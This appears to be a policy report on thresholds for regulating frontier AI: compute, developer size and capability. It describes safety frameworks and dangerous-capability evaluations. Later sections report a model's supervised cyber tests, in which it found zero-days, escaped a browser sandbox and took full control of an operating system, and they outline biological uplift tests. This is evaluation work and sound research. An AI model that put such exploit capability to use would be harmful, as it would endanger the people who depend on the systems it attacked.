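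For a regulator, the relevant rate is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate by tracking the least compute used to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. Compute fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and 60-fold by another. Such estimates often rest on a handful of models, and Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that they are sometimes absurd, such as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's own best guess in February 2026, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold.

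Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Training a model equal to today's 10^26 FLOP model would then take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in December 2028. It would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in January 2029. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log r years, where r is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The next table applies this formula to the assumed rate and to some of the published ones.

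| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Assumption in the example | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI's higher figure | 60-fold | 7 months |

The lowest figure, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, leaves out gains from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers some support for threefold, with three estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But threefold is towards the slow end of the 3- to 60-fold range that Barnett (2026) gives in *The Closing Window*.

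Extending any of these rates far into the future is risky. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's experiments on small models, combined with other research, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating a very long way.

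If efficiency gains shrink for smaller training runs, the compute needed for powerful abilities may not keep falling until anyone can train a model with them at home. Barnett warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One A100 can perform about 10^22 operations in a year at its rated speed. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after a little over eight years, or after four years if it improves tenfold. Both periods are probably too short if the gains shrink for smaller runs.

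### Distillation, reuse and inference

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for an ability as soon as a larger model has it. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If the same ratio applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the copy would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. DistilBERT is very small, however, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. A developer also has to train the larger model first, and that model is above the threshold. A regulator that tests it will at least know which abilities will soon need less compute.

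A developer that builds on an existing model avoids most of the cost of training one. The models available to build on are not far behind the best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The European counting rules handle this kind of reuse better than they handle distillation, except when the modification is small.

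Inference compute is a more fundamental problem, because a developer can improve a model's results by letting it work longer, without more training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU AI Act, the Biden order and Britain's non-statutory code all ignore it. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, Ansari's hundredfold reduction in training compute would require at least ten times as much compute for every answer.

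The recurring cost of inference offers some protection. Barnett points out that if a dangerous use needs a lot of inference compute, only people with access to large data centres can carry it out, and a government may already be monitoring those centres. This protection is likely to weaken, though. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

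### Periodic revision

The simplest fix is to let an official change the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes three attempts: the EU AI Act gave this power to the EU AI Office, the Biden order to the US Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047 to a California agency. Only the EU AI Office has this power today. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) credits the EU's updating procedures with making its rules partly future-proof. But the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and the July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.

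*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. By the April 2025 forecast, this would delay growth in the number of models above the threshold by about two years. The median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, almost the same as the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. The higher threshold would also exclude more of the models that match today's best with less compute.

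Barnett's *The Closing Window* considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, and argues that governments would have to lower that amount whenever developers could build a catastrophically dangerous model below it. To hold back progress for more than a few months, governments would probably also need to restrict research on making AI more efficient.

Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule meant to keep expensive duties limited to a few models, while lowering it makes sense for a rule meant to keep a particular danger covered. A regulator with one threshold and one set of duties has to choose between the two. At the faster estimated rates of progress, it would have to choose again every year.

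### Relative thresholds

A threshold set relative to the largest model's training compute rises as that compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines a version in which a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. The median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold of about a third of the largest model's compute would cover 6 to 8 a year, and one of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

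These figures count only each year's new models, whereas the 165 models above 10^25 are a running total. Subtracting the 2027 medians from those for 2028 gives 48 new models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 under the relative threshold. The relative threshold still reduces a regulator's new cases by more than half, but this is a much smaller reduction than from 165 to 15.

Much of the stability also comes from the forecast's assumption that model sizes, relative to the largest, follow the same pattern every year. This keeps the expected number near the top almost constant, but the range for 2028 is still 7 to 35. Epoch AI varies the pattern and gets a median of 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030, with 3 in its low scenario and 56 in its high one. The actual number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

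One unusually large model can raise a relative threshold considerably. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest model with a published Epoch AI estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have risen about ninefold at the next update. New models trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would no longer have been covered, although they would have been no less capable than before.

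A developer would also need to know how much compute its largest rival had used. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes even its "confident" figures as accurate only within a factor of three. Public estimates are therefore too rough, so a regulator would have to collect the figures privately and announce the result.

The most serious weakness of a relative threshold is that it stops covering new models with a dangerous ability once that ability is no longer new. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the ratio between the two would grow 15-fold a year. In about ten months, an ability that only the largest training run can produce today would need less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at that time, and a new model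 with that ability would be below the relative threshold. Under the same threefold assumption, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover new models as capable as Grok 4 for about three and a half years after Grok 4. If the largest runs stopped growing, the relative threshold would stop rising, and the ten months would become about two years.

A relative threshold may be acceptable if the main danger is surprise. Nobody knows what the most advanced model can do until someone has tested it, whereas researchers have had time to study a year-old ability and prepare defences. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that remain dangerous after everyone understands them, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability doesn't become safer when twenty better models exist, and as training gets cheaper, more people can develop one. Barnett adds that a model that takes 10,000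 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose models for their first tests, but safeguards for an ability already known to be dangerous have to depend on the ability itself.

### Compute as a first screen

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked for expert advice on regulating frontier AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". They accepted several of the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler describe, but objected that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, that more efficient algorithms would force frequent updates, and that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They also pointed to the shift towards inference and the difficulty of accounting for distillation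 and synthetic data. If lawmakers used compute at all, Bommasani and colleagues thought it might work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

Using the threshold as a first filter largely solves the problem of covering too many models, since each harmless one needs only a round of testing. It doesn't catch dangerous models below the threshold, because no one is required to test them. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the number of models to test rises quickly as the threshold falls. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as on its list for 10^25.

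The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 could fill part of this gap. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk. This depends on someone noticing the model, probably after its release, but it is the only fix discussed here that could cover a small model without also covering hundreds of harmless ones. California passed SB 53 three months after Bommasani and colleagues published their report. The law kept a fixed compute threshold and has no way to designate models below it, but it uses the developer's revenue as a second measure.

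## Thresholds set by the size of the developer

A developer threshold selects companies by their revenue or research spending, and the duties can then cover everything those companies build or use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should rely mainly on such thresholds. It calls this approach entity-based regulation, where an entity is a company or a closely related group of companies. The American state laws adopt the approach only in part, because they consider a developer's size only if it has trained a model large enough to pass a compute threshold.

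### Why regulate the company

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two cases that testing each model before release would not prevent. In one, a developer guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. In the other, a developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety systems.

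A model can also do harm without being released. If a developer uses a model with hidden faults to train later models or to watch for intruders, one failure can spread through everything else it builds. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, working with a much weaker model that has it. A compute threshold could cover the agent but exempt the weaker model.

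Regulating the company also avoids some of the counting problems with compute thresholds. In September 2024, OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. A rule for companies of OpenAI's size would have covered both models, however much compute each took.

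Such a rule doesn't need to define a "new" model either. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, and it makes little sense to demand full disclosures after every small change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, with an extra report before an especially risky decision.

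They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug rarely makes that drug more dangerous. The comparison with banks works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change it or fail to protect it. It works less well for open weights, because the developer's conduct after publishing them makes little difference to the copies.

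The other main argument is that these thresholds put the cost of compliance on the companies best able to bear it (Caputo, 2025). A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 25 percent for one with $20 million. A high threshold also lets a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on a handful of companies. But the cost argument concerns ability to pay, not risk, so it justifies exempting small developers only as long as the most dangerous models come from large ones.

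### The tests in law and in proposed bills

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones have to submit the assessments of internal use.

SB 1047 set a compute-cost floor of $100 million, as New York's RAISE Act did at first. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the floor responded to critics who expected falling prices to bring many ordinary models over 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost floor would have determined which models were covered. If computing became half as expensive, the floor would correspond to 2.9 × 10^26. A cost floor is in effect a compute threshold that rises as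 chips get cheaper, exempting increasingly capable models. It also depends on the cost of training rather than the developer's wealth, whereas New York now uses a revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, with no compute threshold. Anthropic combined several of these ideas in a policy framework in June 2026. According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the framework would regulate a developer only if it had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and had either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The article says five companies qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

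California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, omits the revenue option. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with the support of the state's attorney general, to slow AI research at the largest developers. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D over the last 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill's main limits are still blank, and the legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

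| Test | Model condition | Money condition | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, "large frontier developer" | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Above 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in compute costs | Replaced in March 2026 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion on AI R&D, last calendar year or planned for this one | Proposal |
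| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion on AI R&D a year | Proposal |
| SB 27, "very large frontier developer" | At least one model above 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the last 12 months | Introduced |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It will still need some updating, because a company could pass the $1 billion threshold and still be far smaller than the leaders, and more companies will if spending keeps growing. At $1.80 an hour, the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $1 billion rents about 63,000 H100s for a year. OpenAI was using about 27 times as many at the end of 2025.

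### Hard cases

Suppose a firm with 30 employees uses 10^24 FLOP to distil a highly capable model from a much larger one. None of the five tests covers the distilled model, now that New York has dropped its clause on such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover the same model if OpenAI distilled it, because of OpenAI's size. Entity-based regulation therefore addresses distillation only when large companies do it.

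Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could become a serious gap. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, they write, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the models that such regulation would miss. They argue that strict rules on possessing these models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

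A supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has not trained a large enough model. A laboratory that had raised several billion dollars and trained one of the world's best models, but sold nothing, would be a harder case. With no revenue, it would not count as large under SB 53, so it would have no duty to report on internal use, even though its model had no other use. A spending test would cover this laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover it even before it had trained its first large model, whereas SB 27 would cover it only once the model passed 10^25 FLOP.

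When a laboratory belongs to a larger company, as Google DeepMind does to Alphabet and xAI does to SpaceX, whether it counts as large depends on which revenue is included. SB 53 adds up the revenue of all affiliates, so a parent company can't avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The same rule counts a small laboratory as large if it has trained a frontier model and its owner earns enough from an unrelated business, such as selling cars or groceries. Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue, which fits the purpose better but is harder to measure. Someone would have to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. The framework's alternative test, based on research spending, makes that decision less important.

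Companies might also split their spending across several legal entities to keep each one under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Banking regulators look at who controls a company, and labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise. Evasion should also be easier to spot when only a few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

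These doctrines are less useful when a developer buys research from an independent start-up. Lifland and colleagues warn that under SB 27 a start-up could use a large developer's models for AI research, free of the bill's restrictions, and the developer could then obtain the results. The payment might not count towards the $1 billion, since a fee to another company is neither compute nor staff pay in the ordinary sense. If the developer bought the start-up outright, a test of common control would cover the arrangement. Outsourcing research wouldn't help a developer stay under a revenue threshold, because it doesn't reduce the developer's sales.

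Developer thresholds are also a poor tool for regulating open-weight developers abroad. Alibaba has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it would count as large in California if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A small Chinese laboratory might not, even if its model were better. A state has limited power over a foreign company with no staff or customers there, and the American firms that host its published weights are not frontier developers under the state laws. These gaps matter more as open models get closer to the best closed ones.

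### Is company size the wrong measure?

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report helped shape SB 53, were doubtful about thresholds based on generic measures of a developer's size, such as headcount or total revenue. These measures have no particular connection with AI. A few hundred people can build a frontier model, while a company with 100,000 employees may never train one. Bommasani and colleagues also advised lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing its threshold.

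That objection is convincing against revenue or headcount used alone. It is weaker against SB 53, which uses revenue only to separate larger from smaller companies among those that have already trained a frontier model. It is weaker still against spending on frontier AI research, because that is not a generic measure. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an expensive duty, but research spending is a better sign of who is likely to develop something dangerous.

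### The Sacks objection

In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

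*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill with two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, which presumably reserves the heavier duties for large companies, as in California. But the draft defines a frontier developer by compute alone, as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations. This definition is broader than the one in Anthropic's June framework, which would exclude any developer without the required revenue or spending.

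"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if it means companies that train large models from scratch, since most start-ups build on other companies' models. Sacks has a better case about start-ups that modify those models. The draft's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a large open model might count as having trained a frontier model. The draft could copy SB 53's wording, which largely avoids this problem, or apply the revenue and spending tests to both tiers. Either change would answer much of the objection without raising the compute threshold.

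Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised a different change. After safety advocates complained that the bill was too weak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

Sacks's point about costs leads to a broader suspicion that large developers support regulation because it keeps out competitors. Huxiu makes a similar charge, calling the draft's requirements an expensive entry ticket for later arrivals. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the meaningful restrictions in SB 27 and a companion bill apply only to frontier laboratories, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good reply for SB 27, because a start-up below $1 billion in research spending escapes its main limits, but it doesn't help a bill that bases costly duties on compute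 alone. Even with a financial threshold, a growing company's costs rise suddenly when it crosses the line, although by then it has $500 million in revenue or a research budget of $1 billion.

### Can developers game the SB 27 definition?

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry that companies could easily avoid its definition. As they read it, the $1 billion threshold counts only R&D spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer could shift its research to smaller models, which better algorithms are making steadily more useful, and spend less than $1 billion on large ones.

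How easily a developer could stay under the $1 billion limit depends on what counts as research "on" a large model. Renting half of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, roughly the share it devotes to research, would cost about $13 billion a year at $1.80 per H100-hour. If all of that counts, OpenAI would have to move more than nine-tenths of it to smaller models to get under the limit. But developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, and they often try out ideas on small models first. At the same price, a final run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million. If small-scale experiments don't count, a developer might hardly need to change its behaviour, because it could train one such model a year and stay under the limit as long as staff pay and other work on large models came to less than $300 million.

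Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would close this gap, because it counts all research aimed at broadly capable AI, whatever the size of the model. But it depends on the research's "express or foreseeable aim", which a company could dispute. A simpler fix would be to keep the requirement of one model above 10^25 FLOP and count all of the developer's general-purpose AI research towards the $1 billion. That would also count the small experiments that go into a large model, and a developer could no longer get under the limit just by using smaller models.

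## Thresholds set by what a model can do

A capability threshold is a defined dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model has it. The leading developers have built their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that tie abilities to safeguards, around these thresholds. Unlike a developer threshold, a capability threshold can distinguish between models from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It rated only Astra as High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

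### Ability and expected harm

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer or government considers unacceptable. In biology, a capability threshold might be the ability to guide someone with no specialist training through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold might be a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that the model leads to an attack killing more than 1,000 people.

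A model can be over one of these thresholds and under the other. Suppose ten people a year seriously attempt such an attack, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI and a 1-in-1,000 chance with the model's help. The model then adds 10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.009 successful attacks a year, which is 90 times the limit of 0.0001. If safeguards remove 99 percent of that effect, the addition falls to 0.00009, just under the limit. If the number of would-be attackers then doubles, the addition rises to 0.00018, and the model is over the limit again although nothing about it has changed. The model is over the capability threshold in all three cases.

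Those numbers are invented, and real estimates would not be much more reliable. Nuclear engineers can use records of how often components have failed, but numerical estimates of AI risk usually come from asking experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls capability thresholds a compromise because they track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself.

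Once a model has the dangerous ability, developers still have to judge whether the risk of deploying it with safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which amounts to a risk threshold without a number.

### From a threat to a test

Developers start with a threat scenario. They work backwards from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, to the help an attacker would need. They also work forwards from what models can do to the harm that could follow. In the scenario behind Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise.

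The next step is to identify which model ability would remove an important obstacle for the user. For example, novices in a laboratory are likely to get stuck when an experiment fails for a reason that no manual explains, and a model that can diagnose the failure would help them continue. The Frontier Model Forum lists other abilities worth testing, including helping to obtain materials, reasoning about science at an expert level and carrying out biological research without supervision.

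Developers can't test these abilities by having someone make a weapon, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, changing several steps if the procedure came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts answered the questions, and OpenAI set its "indicative threshold" at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48.4 percent, or 63.5 percent after adjusting for questions it refused to answer. The test measures whether a model can explain a failure on paper, but not whether a novice could use the explanation.

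OpenAI uses harder stand-in tests for its higher biological level, which concerns experts creating new pathogens. The data for the three newest tests come from unpublished experiments, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. For these tests, OpenAI also reports results from a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The table gives the better result where OpenAI reports two.

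| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package their contents | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cell receptors let three bat coronaviruses in | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

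Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. The table is therefore good evidence that Astra was not close to perfect prediction, but weaker evidence that it was not close to being dangerous.

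That uncertainty is one reason for a safety margin. Several frameworks have lower levels that trigger precautions well before a model reaches the level the developer considers intolerable. The margin has to be at least as wide as the possible improvement between one round of tests and the next, which can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI wrote to resemble parts of its own systems, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved ten.

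A developer can also leave a safety margin by applying safeguards before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

### What counts as significant help

By May 2025, six large developers had adopted slight variations on the same biological threshold. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary, a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise "to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. The improvement over what they could do without the model is called uplift.

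The developers describe the necessary uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they haven't agreed how much uplift any of these words requires. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success, few people would worry about a rise from one in a million to two in a million, but a rise from 5 to 10 percent would be alarming. The wording doesn't specify whether the ratio or the absolute change matters, or how to count a model that only saves time. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach different conclusions without either breaking its own rules.

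The result also depends on what the model is compared with. In 2025 Anthropic compared attackers who had full access to its model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used whatever research and tools were public at the time. A fixed baseline keeps the standard constant, but a new model may eventually exceed it while offering nothing that people can't already get elsewhere. A moving baseline avoids this problem but allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent over the one before, no single increase may look significant, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6.

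Even a large uplift in knowledge may not be enough for an attack, because the attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute thresholds. But a developer has much stronger reason to worry about a model that crosses the shared threshold than about one that is merely large.

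### Where the companies' thresholds differ

The next table compares three developers' thresholds. OpenAI's come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it was still applying in late 2026. The wording of Google DeepMind's biological threshold comes from version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, and its other entries come from the September 2025 version. Anthropic's entries are based on the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

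| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, lower level | Significant help with non-novel weapons for people with basic technical training | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor", substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties |
| Biology, higher level | Significant help with novel weapons | Critical: an expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model can make a threat without human help | None |
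| Cyber operations | No formal threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or fully automates any Google AI research team at similar cost |

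The companies agree most closely on the threshold for helping novices with known biological weapons, and differ more at the higher level. In 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced state programs", whereas a model could meet OpenAI's by helping a single expert. OpenAI also counts a model that can run the laboratory equipment and needs no expert.

The developers' thresholds differ most in cyber operations. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by how well defended the targets are and how little human help the model needs. Google DeepMind's is closer to a risk threshold, because it depends on how much harm attackers would do with the model. Better defences across the internet could therefore keep a model under Google DeepMind's threshold without changing whether it can break into a given system. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyber operations. It may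 still consider the danger, but outsiders have no published standard for checking its judgement.

A model can reach OpenAI's High level for AI research by assisting researchers, while Anthropic's threshold requires a model to come much closer to replacing them or greatly speeding up their work. A High rating from OpenAI is therefore not evidence that the model would cross Anthropic's threshold. Models can also reach a threshold quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra correctly diagnosed 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, still below the company's indicative threshold for High on that test. Its successor received the High rating less than eleven weeks later.

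### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High.

A model reaches Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system has extra protections against attack.

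Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which involves 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But this was one of the least reliable tests, because Astra had probably read about some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

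OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real targets and supervised without offering ideas. The model could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

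OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access. They may also differ because "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection.

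OpenAI's published evidence gives detailed results for one browser and one operating system, and it is debatable whether that amounts to "many" critical systems. Rating Astra as Critical still looks sensible, because a mistaken Critical rating meant some delay and extra safeguards, while a mistaken High rating could have led to an attack on infrastructure. Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", it also tightened security more than three weeks before it settled the question.

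### Mythos 5.2 and the novice trial

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

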